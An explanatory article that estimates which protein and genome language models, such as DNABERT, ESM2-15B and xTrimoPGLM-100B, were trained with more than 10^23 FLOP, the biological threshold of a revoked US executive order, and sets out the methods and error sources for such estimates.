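# Which protein and genome models were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP

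## Protein and genome models, and the 10^23 line

A protein language model is a neural network that learns patterns from large collections of amino-acid sequences, and a genome language model does the same with DNA or RNA sequences. Biologists use these models to judge whether a mutation is likely to damage a protein, to propose new proteins, and to build other software. In October 2023, a US executive order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but people still use the threshold to gauge how large biological models have become.

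### What a model learns from hidden letters

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 standard kinds, each with its own letter, so biologists can write a protein as a string of text. In training, software hides some of the letters and the network predicts them from the ones still visible. The software then adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error in its predictions, and repeats this over millions of sequences. Nobody has to label anything, because the hidden letters are the right answers. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) explains that this suits biology well because there are hundreds of millions of unlabelled sequences, while validated labels, such as a note that a variant causes disease, are scarce and take a lot of work to produce.

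The exercise has a few versions. ESM2, a protein model from Meta, fills in letters hidden at random positions. ProGen2, another protein model, and Evo, a genome model, predict each letter from the ones before it, which makes them well suited to generating new sequences. *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025), a review for the US National Academies, also describes a more general version of the hidden-letter exercise, in which the network restores a corrupted sequence step by step. The protein model ESM3 works this way.

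Good guesses depend on regularities that evolution has left in the sequences. Two amino acids that touch each other in the folded protein tend to mutate together, so the letter at one position helps predict the letter at the other, even when the two are far apart along the chain. In DNA, the network learns short motifs such as the TATA box, which occurs in many promoters (the stretches that control when a cell reads a gene). After training, the network can score how plausible any sequence is. If swapping one amino acid makes a protein much less plausible, the swap is more likely to disrupt the protein's function, so the score gives a rough estimate of the mutation's effect without laboratory data on that protein. Cai and colleagues caution that the rules of the biological "grammar" are largely unknown, so when a model does well on a test, it can be hard to tell whether it has learned a general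 principle or a shortcut that happens to work there.

A structure predictor, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, also takes an amino-acid sequence as input, but it outputs the protein's three-dimensional shape. It needs training sequences whose structures are known, whereas a language model can train on sequences alone because it learns to reconstruct its input. Known structures are much rarer than sequences. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, from the research institute Epoch AI, lists about 213,000 experimentally determined structures in the Protein Data Bank, compared with 365 million entries in UniRef, the most common source of training sequences for protein models.

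Structure predictors and protein language models overlap. Meta built the structure predictor ESMFold on top of a protein language model, for example, and other researchers have adapted AlphaFold 2 to predict the effects of mutations. Epoch AI therefore groups both types as "biological sequence models". An accurate count of the training compute for a model like ESMFold has to include the compute used to train its language model.

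### FLOP, parameters, tokens and passes

The size of a training run is described in terms of parameters, tokens, passes and FLOP. Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A token is one unit of training text. In protein models that is usually one amino acid, so a protein of 300 amino acids makes 300 tokens. Some genome models use one token per DNA letter, while others group several letters into a block, so 3,000 letters make 3,000 tokens in the first kind of model but 500 in a model that uses blocks of six. A pass, or epoch, is one reading of the whole training set. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication.

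Take a toy protein model with 10 million parameters and a training set of one million proteins, each 300 amino acids long. One pass covers 300 million tokens, and two passes cover 600 million. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so the total is

6 × 10,000,000 × 600,000,000 = 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP.

With four passes instead of two the total would double, although the training set would not contain a single extra protein.

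The number of operations in a training run doesn't depend on how fast the computer is. Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second in the number format common in training. At that speed it would finish the toy run in about two minutes. A chip a hundred times slower would take a little over three hours to do the same 3.6 × 10^16 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations needed to train a model, and warns against confusing it with a machine's performance per second. The two are easy to confuse because FLOP (total work) and FLOP/s (speed) look alike, and many writers use "FLOPs" for either.

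Heim and Koessler also give 1.9 × 10^20 as the number of operations one A100 performs in a week at peak speed. At that rate, 10^23 operations would take one chip about ten years, or about 530 chips one week. Real training runs reach only part of the peak speed and need correspondingly more chip time, so people who estimate compute either count operations from parameters and tokens, as above, or start from chips and hours and correct for idle capacity. By the toy calculation, a model with 10 billion parameters passes 10^23 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

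### The wording of the order

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and Section 4.2(b)(i) set two compute thresholds (Federal Register, 2023). The general threshold covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower and covered models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with computing power "greater than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations". Both thresholds counted integer operations, so a developer could not get under either one by changing the number format.

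A company above a threshold had to tell the government about its training activities, who held the model's weights (the trained parameters), how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behavior. The same part of the order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^23 operations in under 17 minutes and 10^26 in about twelve days.

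Both training-compute thresholds were interim and applied until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions to replace them. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. The proposed text kept only the 10^26 threshold for models. In the accompanying notice, the department acknowledged the 10^23 biological threshold and left it to "a separate survey".

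Under the proposal, a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in a neural network, was to count as two operations, in line with industry convention. Counting it as one would halve the total, so a model just above the line would fall below it.

The order was in force for just under fifteen months. Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), revoked it on January 20, 2025.

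Epoch AI noticed early that the word "primarily" left a gap. Galactica-120B, a language model for scientific text, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its data included large protein and gene databases. Most of the data was text, however, so the biological line probably did not apply. Epoch AI also considered a hypothetical general model trained with 10^25 operations, which would typically use around ten trillion tokens. Its training data could include all of the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in public databases and still count as mostly non-biological, because at 300 amino acids each, those sequences come to about 2 trillion tokens, a fifth of the total. The model would also be well below the 10^26 line, so neither line would apply to it.

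There is a second loose end, less often remarked on. The reporting duty fell on companies developing "dual-use foundation models", and the order's definition of that term includes having "at least tens of billions of parameters". Most biological models are much smaller. A model with a few billion parameters can still pass 10^23 operations if its developers train it on enough tokens, and a lawyer could have argued that it fell outside the definition. The words "any model" in section 4.2(b) point the other way, and Epoch AI read the order as covering any primarily biological model above the line. I

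t seems the more natural reading, since the order gave biological models a test of their own. Nationality mattered too: the Commerce Department's proposal reached only US persons and organizations, so a Chinese laboratory could train a model of any size without owing a report. To call a model "over the line" is therefore a statement about its training compute, and whether its developer ever had a legal duty to report is a separate matter.

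### The size of 10^23, and its use since the revocation

A training run of 10^23 operations is modest for a general language model but large for a biological one. Epoch AI describes a protein model that took about 6 × 10^23 operations as roughly at the scale of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, so the 10^23 line is somewhat below GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found compute estimates ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, with a run at the top of that range costing in the high millions of dollars. The largest biology-specific runs used about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading general models.

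The 10^23 line has had no legal force since January 2025, but people appear to still use it for practical reasons. It is a published number specific to biological models, and Epoch AI's first analysis sorted models by their distance from it, so later models can be placed on the same scale. Newer federal policy offers no obvious substitute. The law firm Paul Weiss describes the executive order of June 2, 2026 as a voluntary review that identifies very capable models by benchmarks, which the government has yet to develop and may classify. Outsiders could not apply a classified benchmark to a protein model, but they can often estimate its training compute from a paper that gives the number of parameters and tokens.

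Heim and Koessler make a similar case for compute thresholds. Compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outside parties such as cloud providers can verify it. But their argument is about general-purpose models, and even for those they would use a threshold only as a first filter, because some models trained with little compute may be dangerous and some trained with a great deal may not be.

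In biology, the link between compute and capability looks even weaker. Epoch AI judges that the availability and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for their potential misuse. This is a good reason not to treat 10^23 FLOP as a threshold for danger, but the number can still serve as a measure of scale, and Epoch AI has continued to collect compute estimates. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov presented a database of more than 360 biological models with new compute estimates, intended for researchers and policymakers. In the larger survey that followed, however, only a small subset of models had estimates, partly because biological models vary too much in design for one formula to fit them all.

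## How training compute is estimated, and how far off it can be

Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, the guide to its database, describes several ways to determine a model's training compute. Epoch uses the developers' reported figure where one exists. Otherwise, it counts the training operations if the inputs for that calculation are public, and if they aren't, it estimates compute from the chips and the training time. It also accepts estimates from a run's cost or from benchmark scores, which help when developers disclose very little.

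A reported figure is usually the best of these, but developers have to calculate it too. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose AI models describe a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach for companies that must estimate their own compute. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent. That is reasonable for a company with its own training logs, whereas an outsider with only the published paper often can't get within a factor of two. But outsiders can't check those logs, and *FLOP around and find out* points out that the compute thresholds in current AI laws rest entirely on developers' own reports.

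### Counting operations

Training compute is usually estimated as six operations per parameter per token. Two of the six come from the forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction. The chip multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the result to a running sum.

The other four come from the backward pass, in which the software works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer of the network it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs in order to continue to the layer before. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about four operations per parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives this two-to-one ratio and explains that the final step, changing the parameters, adds little because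 the software does it only once per large batch of data. The total is therefore

training compute ≈ 3 × 2 × parameters × tokens in the dataset × passes.

Some measuring tools count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation instead of two, so a developer who copies a tool's number may report half the usual figure.

### Estimating from hardware

The hardware estimate requires no knowledge of the network's design:

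training compute ≈ chips × training time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilization.

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always below 100 percent because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs on many chips.

### DNABERT, calculated both ways

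DNABERT is an early genome language model, and a convenient test case because Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *DNABERT*, published the inputs for both methods. They trained it on the human genome for about 25 days with eight Nvidia 2080 Ti chips. Epoch AI assumed a peak speed of 27 trillion operations per second for each chip and a utilization of 30 percent. Since 25 days are 2,160,000 seconds, the hardware estimate is

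8 × 2,160,000 × 2.7 × 10^13 × 0.3 = 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

For the count, Epoch AI took the 120,000 training steps in the paper, each with 2,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. That makes about 123 billion tokens. With 110 million parameters, the count is

6 × 110,000,000 × 512 × 2,000 × 120,000 = 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP.

Epoch AI then took the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product), which is 1.07 × 10^20 FLOP. A geometric mean suits errors that multiply because it differs from both estimates by the same factor, here about 1.3.

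The two results differ by a factor of 1.7, which is also the largest gap Epoch AI found when it compared the methods on a few other models. But the count for DNABERT used 110 million parameters, which is the figure for BERT, the text model whose design DNABERT copies. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *DNABERT-2*, list 86 to 89 million for DNABERT, depending on the version. *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae* attributes the difference to DNABERT's smaller vocabulary, which needs a smaller table of token values. Looking up a value in that table takes no arithmetic, so the lower number is better for estimating compute. With 86 million parameters, the count falls to 6.3 × 10^19 and the gap widens to a factor of 2.2.

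Zhou and colleagues also give enough detail to repeat the calculation for DNABERT's successor, DNABERT-2, and for the largest Nucleotide Transformer, a genome model from a different group. The hardware column below assumes 30 percent utilization and the A100's peak of 312 trillion operations per second.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens read | Chips and time | Count (FLOP) | Hardware estimate (FLOP) | Hardware ÷ count |
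|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT | 86 million | 122 billion | 8 × 2080 Ti, 25 days | 6.3 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.2 |
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 262 billion | 8 × 2080 Ti, 14 days | 1.8 × 10^20 | 7.8 × 10^19 | 0.4 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 2.5 billion | 300 billion | 128 × A100, 28 days | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.9 × 10^22 | 6.3 |

The hardware estimate for DNABERT-2 is too low. To perform the counted operations in 14 days, the eight consumer chips would have had to run at 70 percent of their assumed peak of 27 trillion operations per second each, which is hard to believe. The assumed peak is probably too low, because the 2080 Ti also has tensor cores, faster circuits built for matrix arithmetic. The hardware estimate for the Nucleotide Transformer is too high. Its operation count corresponds to only about 5 percent of the A100's peak, so the chips probably ran in a slower number format,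 spent much of the time idle, or both.

Given the token numbers, I trust the count more for each model because it needs no guess about hardware speed. All three models are well below 10^23 FLOP by either estimate, so the choice of method doesn't affect whether they pass the threshold. If a model were near the threshold, a sixfold disagreement between the estimates would make the result depend on which one was used.

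### Errors in the count

A compute estimate can be far off if it uses the size of the dataset instead of the number of tokens the model was trained on. DNABERT's dataset contains 2.75 billion DNA letters, but the model was trained on about 122 billion tokens, or about 44 passes through the data. Assuming a single pass would give 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 44 times too low. Epoch AI records dataset size and number of passes in separate fields, and as of June 2025 only 105 of the 368 models in its biology database had an entry for passes. ESM3's training compute also depends on how many times its developers repeated their data.

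Even the number of training examples can differ between sources. When NVIDIA retrained DNABERT, it used 400,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 51 million sequences, and described this as roughly the number of samples in the original training. The steps and batch size in the DNABERT paper give 240 million. The paper is the better authority, and its figure is consistent with the token count in Zhou and colleagues. An estimate based on NVIDIA's description would be almost five times lower.

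Estimates for genome models can also be wrong because DNA letters are mistaken for tokens. DNABERT cuts DNA into overlapping blocks, with a new block starting at every letter, so it has about as many tokens as letters. The Nucleotide Transformer uses blocks of six letters that don't overlap, so it has a sixth as many tokens as letters. DNABERT-2 merges common letter combinations into longer tokens, which shortens the text about fivefold. If a paper gives its training data in letters, reading that figure as tokens makes the token count six times too high for the Nucleotide Transformer and about five times too high for DNABERT-2.

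Padding usually matters less. Software often fills short sequences with blank tokens so that every sequence in a batch has the same length. Ji and colleagues used DNA sequences between 5 and 510 letters long, but Epoch AI counts each one as if it filled all 512 positions. If the lengths were spread evenly, about half the positions would be blank. Chips still do arithmetic on blanks unless the software skips them, so Epoch AI's figure may be right for the total computation even if only about half of it was on real DNA.

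A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The formula should therefore count only the parameters used for each token, which are those in the active experts and in the parts that every token passes through. If a model has 16 billion parameters but uses 4 billion for each token, using the total would overstate its compute by a factor of four.

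The factor of six is also accurate only if the network uses each parameter once per token and does little other work. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, come close, but they also compare tokens with one another in a step called attention, which takes more work as the sequence gets longer. For a model with DNABERT's dimensions, the layer formulas in Epoch AI's guide imply that attention adds about 11 percent to the simple count at 512 tokens. At 8,192 tokens, a length more useful for genomes, it would bring the total to about 2.8 times that count. Attention adds a smaller share in larger models, because the number of parameters grows faster than the attention work.

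The rule can fail completely for other designs. A convolutional network slides small filters over its input and reuses the same parameters at every position. In an example from Epoch AI's guide, a layer with 2,000 parameters is applied at 40,000 positions in an image. Its forward pass takes 160 million operations per image, while two operations per parameter would give 4,000. The error is smaller for a DNA sequence, because each position is roughly one token. But AlphaFold 2 applies many of its parameters to every pair of amino acids in a protein, so the rule would greatly underestimate the compute for a model like that.

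Counting layer by layer avoids this problem, but a mistake in one formula can make the estimate badly wrong. The guide's worked example puts that same convolutional layer at about 1 trillion operations, 6,400 times too many, because it squares the height and width of the image, whereas the guide's own table squares the width of the filter. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current version of the method, repeats the faulty formula. For unusual designs, a hardware estimate is often safer.

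Recomputation is a smaller source of error. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but the software can discard them to save memory and calculate them again later. Doing this for the whole network adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, a third more. Epoch AI prefers a measure of utilization that excludes these repeated operations. If a developer reports one that includes them, an estimate based on hardware can be up to a third higher than one based on parameters and tokens.

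### Errors in the hardware estimate

None of the 368 models in Epoch AI's biology database had a recorded utilization as of June 2025, so hardware estimates have to assume one. The figures in Epoch AI's guide range from 10 percent, for projects that make little effort to optimize, to 75 percent, for some convolutional networks on a single chip. For large language models on many chips, the highest is 62 percent, for one of Google's systems. GPT-3 reached about 25 percent. An estimate that assumes 30 percent is three times too high if the true utilization was 10 percent, and about half the true figure if the utilization was 62 percent. If the assumed and true values are both within the usual range of 30 to 50 percent, the error is at most a factor of 1.7. Small academic teams, which build many biological models, are probably nearer the low end than companies with engineers who specialize in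 optimizing training.

Number format can matter more, because a chip performs many more operations per second on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit numbers, and researchers often don't report which they used. In Epoch AI's averages for chips in 2021 papers, peak speed is 5.7 times as high with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit numbers. For MedBERT, a medical model trained for one week on a single V100 chip, Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four. Without better information, Epoch AI assumes 32-bit numbers for models before 2019 and the fastest suitable format for large corporate models after that. It also asked a couple of PhD students how they set up their training, and their answers suggest that the software's default settings are a good guess for academic work.

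The number format affects only the speed term in the formula. Epoch AI counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit operation.

Data sheets for the A100 and later Nvidia chips also list a peak speed that assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips certain zeros. This speed is twice the normal peak, but ordinary training runs don't use sparsity, so using the higher number doubles the estimate.

### Which runs to include

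Two people can use the same inputs and still get different totals because they count different training runs. Epoch AI recommends counting the final model's training and leaving out trial runs, partly because developers rarely report them. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes leading AI companies as spending more on compute for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models than for final training runs. If the final run is less than half of the total, counting everything would more than double the figure.

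Ji and colleagues trained four versions of DNABERT, which cut the DNA into blocks of three, four, five or six letters. The estimate of about 10^20 FLOP is for one version, and the whole project used at least four times as much. The team planned to train for 200,000 steps but stopped at 120,000, when the error had almost stopped falling, so an estimate based on the planned number would be two thirds too high.

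If developers resume an old run or train a finished model on more data, the new operations are added to the old ones. The addition may be tiny. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of DNABERT-2 on a further 0.41 billion tokens after the original 262 billion, which added less than 0.2 percent. The later training can also make up most of the total, and a paper about it may contain little information about the earlier stage.

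Some models are built on a base model, a pretrained model that developers use as a starting point or as a component. Epoch AI includes the base model's training compute in the total and records the compute for later fine-tuning separately. How much the base model adds varies. If a team uses 10^21 FLOP to adapt a protein model that took 10^23 FLOP to train, the total is about 100 times the team's own compute and exceeds the 10^23 threshold.

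Distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", complicates estimates further. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that current policies typically count only the student's training. In its example, training the text model DistilBERT took 3 percent of the compute used to train its teacher, so including the teacher would multiply the figure by more than 30.

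### Epoch AI's confidence classes

Epoch AI expresses this uncertainty by giving most records one of three confidence classes. It is 90 percent confident that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the recorded value for "Confident" records, a factor of 10 for "Likely" ones and a factor of 31 for "Speculative" ones.

A record is Confident if the developers reported the numbers directly, or if the only missing input is an ordinary utilization rate. It can be Likely if an input is ambiguous, such as MedBERT's unknown number format. It is Speculative if even the hardware or the training time is mostly a guess, as it is for GPT-4. The class applies to whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain. That is usually compute, but a Likely record can occasionally have a good compute figure and a poor dataset figure.

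The table shows, for each class, the chance that a model's true training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP when its recorded value is half, twice or twenty times that amount. The percentages assume that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is a common assumption but not one that Epoch AI states.

| Recorded compute | Confident (factor of 3) | Likely (factor of 10) | Speculative (factor of 31) |
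|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23 (16%) | 5 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^23 (31%) | 1.6 × 10^21 to 1.6 × 10^24 (37%) |
| 2 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 (84%) | 2 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^24 (69%) | 6.5 × 10^21 to 6.2 × 10^24 (63%) |
| 2 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 (over 99%) | 2 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^25 (98%) | 6.5 × 10^22 to 6.2 × 10^25 (92%) |

For the two models near the 10^23 FLOP threshold, even the best confidence class leaves about a one-in-six chance that the recorded value is on the wrong side. For a model recorded at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a Likely rating is enough, because the whole range of the estimate is above the threshold.

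Epoch AI's confidence ratings don't rule out clerical errors. Its DNABERT record is rated Confident, and the rating is justified for the estimate of 1.07 × 10^20 FLOP, since every calculation above that used the right number of tokens came within a factor of three of it. But the sample entries for DNABERT in the documentation list 16 million parameters and four chips, while the calculation next to them uses 110 million parameters and eight chips. The arithmetic is worth redoing for any model whose place above or below 10^23 FLOP depends on it.

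### Clearly over, borderline and below

Models fall into three groups, based on how certain it is that their training compute exceeded 10^23 FLOP. A model is clearly over the threshold if every reasonable estimate of its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. It is borderline if reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold or within a factor of three of it (about 3.3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP). It is below the threshold if no reasonable estimate comes near it.

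The factor of three matches the error range of Epoch AI's Confident class, so a model gets a firm label only if it is further from 10^23 FLOP than the error in a good estimate. Models at 5 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP are both borderline, however careful the calculation. A model at 2 × 10^24 is clearly over the threshold if its record is Confident or Likely. If the record is Speculative, the range extends down to 6.5 × 10^22, and the model stays borderline until someone finds better inputs or a second method gives a similar answer. DNABERT's estimate is about a thousandth of the threshold, so the model would be below it even with a Speculative record.

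## To January 2024: near misses and the first model over the line

The first transformer models for proteins were also trained with far less than 10^23 FLOP. TAPE, a collection of benchmark tasks from 2019, included a model with 38 million parameters, and Meta's ESM-1b, from about the same time, had 650 million. Both sizes are from *DeepSecE*, a paper on bacterial proteins. At six operations per parameter per token, reaching 10^23 FLOP would have required training the TAPE model on about 440 trillion tokens and ESM-1b on about 26 trillion. Public protein databases contain about 2 trillion tokens in total.

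In 2021, the ProtTrans project produced much larger models. Elnaggar and colleagues trained six existing text-model designs on protein sequences containing 393 billion amino acids. According to the survey *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022), they used 5,616 GPUs and one TPU Pod, a cluster of Google's AI chips. *The Historical Evolution and Significance of Multiple Sequence Alignment* lists two of the ProtTrans models, ProtT5-XL and ProtT5-XXL, at about 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

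The most useful source on the compute of these models is *xTrimoPGLM* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which describes the model that eventually passed 10^23 FLOP. An appendix compares the training compute of 18 protein models. Chen, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt each network from its published settings and code, counted the operations in a forward pass layer by layer, and multiplied by three to include the backward pass. They calculated the number of tokens by multiplying training steps by batch size and sequence length, which accounts for repeated passes over the data but also counts any padding. For ProtGPT2 alone, they instead estimated compute from the hardware, assuming that 128 A100 chips ran for four days at 120 trillion operations per second each (38 percent of peak speed), which gives 5.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

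The table below sets their figures for the larger models beside the simple count of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens read | Simple count (FLOP) | Chen and colleagues (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGen | 1.2 billion | 1,049 billion | 7.6 × 10^21 | 7.6 × 10^21 |
| ProtT5-XL | 2.8 billion | 1,929 billion | 3.2 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| ProtT5-XXL | 11 billion | 1,039 billion | 6.9 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
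| ProGen2-xlarge | 6.4 billion | 350 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| ESM2-650M | 650 million | 1,000 billion | 3.9 × 10^21 | 4.4 × 10^21 |
| ESM2-3B | 2.8 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| ESM2-15B | 15 billion | 864 billion | 7.8 × 10^22 | 5.1 × 10^22 |
| Ankh-large | 1.9 billion | 952 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | 6.5 × 10^21 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 1,000 billion | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^23 |

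The columns agree to within about 13 percent for ProGen, ProGen2-xlarge, xTrimoPGLM-100B and the two smaller ESM2 models. Where the layer-by-layer figure is higher, this is probably because the simple count leaves out attention.

The two ProtT5 models and Ankh-large are different. For them, the layer-by-layer figure is only a little over half the simple count. All three consist of two networks, an encoder that reads the damaged sequence and a decoder that writes out the missing parts. If each token passes through only one of the two, it uses roughly half the parameters, and the right factor is about three operations per parameter instead of six. For ProtT5-XXL that gives

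3 × 11,000,000,000 × 1,039,000,000,000 = 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP,

which is close to the 3.7 × 10^22 in the appendix. Chen and colleagues don't discuss the gap, but this explanation fits both ProtT5 models. ProtT5-XXL is therefore just inside the borderline range, which begins at about 3.3 × 10^22. Even the simple count, which is too high for this design, leaves it under the line.

The appendix lists 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP for ProtBERT, another ProtTrans model. That is implausibly low, since a single A100 could do it in about a hundredth of a second. The entry also gives ProtBERT the same parameter and token counts as ProtT5-XL. Epoch AI puts ProtBERT at 10^22 FLOP or more in its analysis of biological models and the executive order. The appendix figure may be a misprint for 2.5 × 10^22, but the parameter and token counts are also in doubt, so ProtBERT has the weakest estimate of this group.

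Epoch AI also gives "1e22 FLOP or more" for the Nucleotide Transformer, the largest genome model of the period. The two estimates above were 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP from the operation count and 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP from the hardware, so only the hardware estimate exceeds 10^22. Their geometric mean is 1.2 × 10^22, so Epoch AI may have averaged the two, as it did for DNABERT.

### ESM2-15B, the closest call

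Meta released ESM2 in 2022 in six sizes, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. The largest, ESM2-15B, came closer to 10^23 FLOP than the other models above but did not clearly pass it. Its training compute depends mainly on the number of training tokens, which published descriptions report slightly differently.

The usual figure is 1 trillion. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, describe the ESM2 models from 150 million parameters upward as having read nearly 1 trillion tokens in 45 passes. They put the training set at about 20 billion tokens, so 45 passes would be 900 billion. The appendix by Chen and colleagues has a separate number for each size: 1 trillion tokens for the smaller models it covers, and 864 billion for ESM2-15B. The three possible counts are

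- 864 billion tokens: 6 × 15 billion × 864 billion = 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP
- 900 billion tokens: 6 × 15 billion × 900 billion = 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP
- 1 trillion tokens: 6 × 15 billion × 1 trillion = 9.0 × 10^22 FLOP

The 864 billion figure is probably the best of these, because it is specific to this model and Chen and colleagues calculated it from the training steps and batch size. The trillion looks like a rounded number for the whole family. In any case, reaching 10^23 FLOP would have required training on 1.11 trillion tokens, and nobody gives a number that high.

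Including attention would still leave ESM2-15B below 10^23 FLOP. The model has 48 layers and accepts proteins of up to 1,022 amino acids, according to NVIDIA's *ESM-2 (TransformerEngine-Optimized) Overview* (2025). For a network of this shape, attention adds only about 3 percent to the compute even if every sequence has the maximum length, which would raise the highest count from 9.0 × 10^22 to 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

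Recomputation could make the difference. If Meta used it for the whole network, the factor of six becomes eight, and the total is

8 × 15 billion × 864 billion = 1.04 × 10^23 FLOP,

just over the line. Epoch AI's convention leaves the repeated operations out. But the executive order set its threshold by the quantity of computing power used, without mentioning repeated work, and a cautious lawyer might have included it. For a model this close to the line, the choice of convention can change the answer.

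Two other published figures point to a lower total. The first is the 5.1 × 10^22 in the appendix, which is hard to reconcile with the other numbers in the same row. The layer-by-layer method gives slightly more than the simple count for the smaller ESM2 models, as it should, but a third less for ESM2-15B, which has the same design. With 15 billion parameters, 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP would be enough for only about 570 billion tokens. One guess is that the forward pass was multiplied by two instead of three, which would give a number close to the printed one. The parameter and token figures look sound, so the simple count is the better estimate.

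The second figure comes from a comparison with ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale released in 2024. According to NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design*, ESM3 took roughly 25 times as many operations to train as ESM2. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP, so ESM2 would have taken about 4 × 10^22, which is about half of what the count gives.

That comparison deserves some weight, because EvolutionaryScale grew out of a Meta research unit and NVIDIA probably got the numbers from the company. But the announcement doesn't identify the ESM2 model used in the comparison. If ESM3 took 10^24 FLOP, it used about 13 times as much compute as ESM2-15B by the simple count and about 60 times as much as ESM2-3B. Neither ratio matches the announced 25. With the doubtful figure of 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP, the ratio would be about 20, which is closer.

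The factor of 60 for data can't refer to tokens read in training, either. ESM3 has 98 billion parameters, 6.5 times as many as ESM2-15B, so 60 times as many tokens would mean almost 400 times the compute. The factor fits the number of distinct proteins. NVIDIA gives almost 2.8 billion sequences for ESM3, and a sixtieth of that is about 46 million. One dataset that Meta's team compiled for its protein models has 45 million sequences, according to Cheng and colleagues. The ratios in the announcement were meant to convey scale, and they are too loose to settle whether a model crossed the line when its count is within about 25 percent of it.

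Even the exact number of chips and days wouldn't settle whether ESM2-15B exceeded 10^23 FLOP, because uncertainty about utilization would still change the result by a factor of 1.7, and 7.8 × 10^22 is only a factor of 1.3 below the threshold. Epoch AI's early analysis doesn't help much, since it lists ESM2-15B only as 10^22 FLOP or more. It also describes xTrimoPGLM-100B as "a few-fold" larger, while the counts in the table imply a factor of about eight.

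ESM2-15B is therefore borderline, and probably a little under 10^23 FLOP. If the estimate of 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP has the error range of Epoch AI's Confident class, the bell-curve assumption used earlier gives about a 35 percent chance that the true figure is over 10^23. The inputs to the estimate are better than that class requires, so the real chance is probably lower, unless repeated operations count toward the total.

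### Why the next step needed more data

Meta got ESM2-15B this close to 10^23 FLOP by training it on the same proteins more than 40 times. Cheng and colleagues argue that this approach was reaching its limits. They observe that ESM2 improved only marginally when it grew from 3 billion to 15 billion parameters. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fill in hidden letters in protein sequences, repeating a small dataset many times. The model overfitted, meaning it memorized the training proteins and got worse at predicting new ones. They solved the problem by adding metagenomic sequences, which biologists get by sequencing all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater without separating the organisms.

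They also trained more than 300 models to find out how to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and tokens. For models that fill in hidden letters, the best division followed these formulas, where C is the training compute in FLOP:

parameters = 6.19 × 10^-8 × C^0.776

tokens = 2.02 × 10^6 × C^0.230

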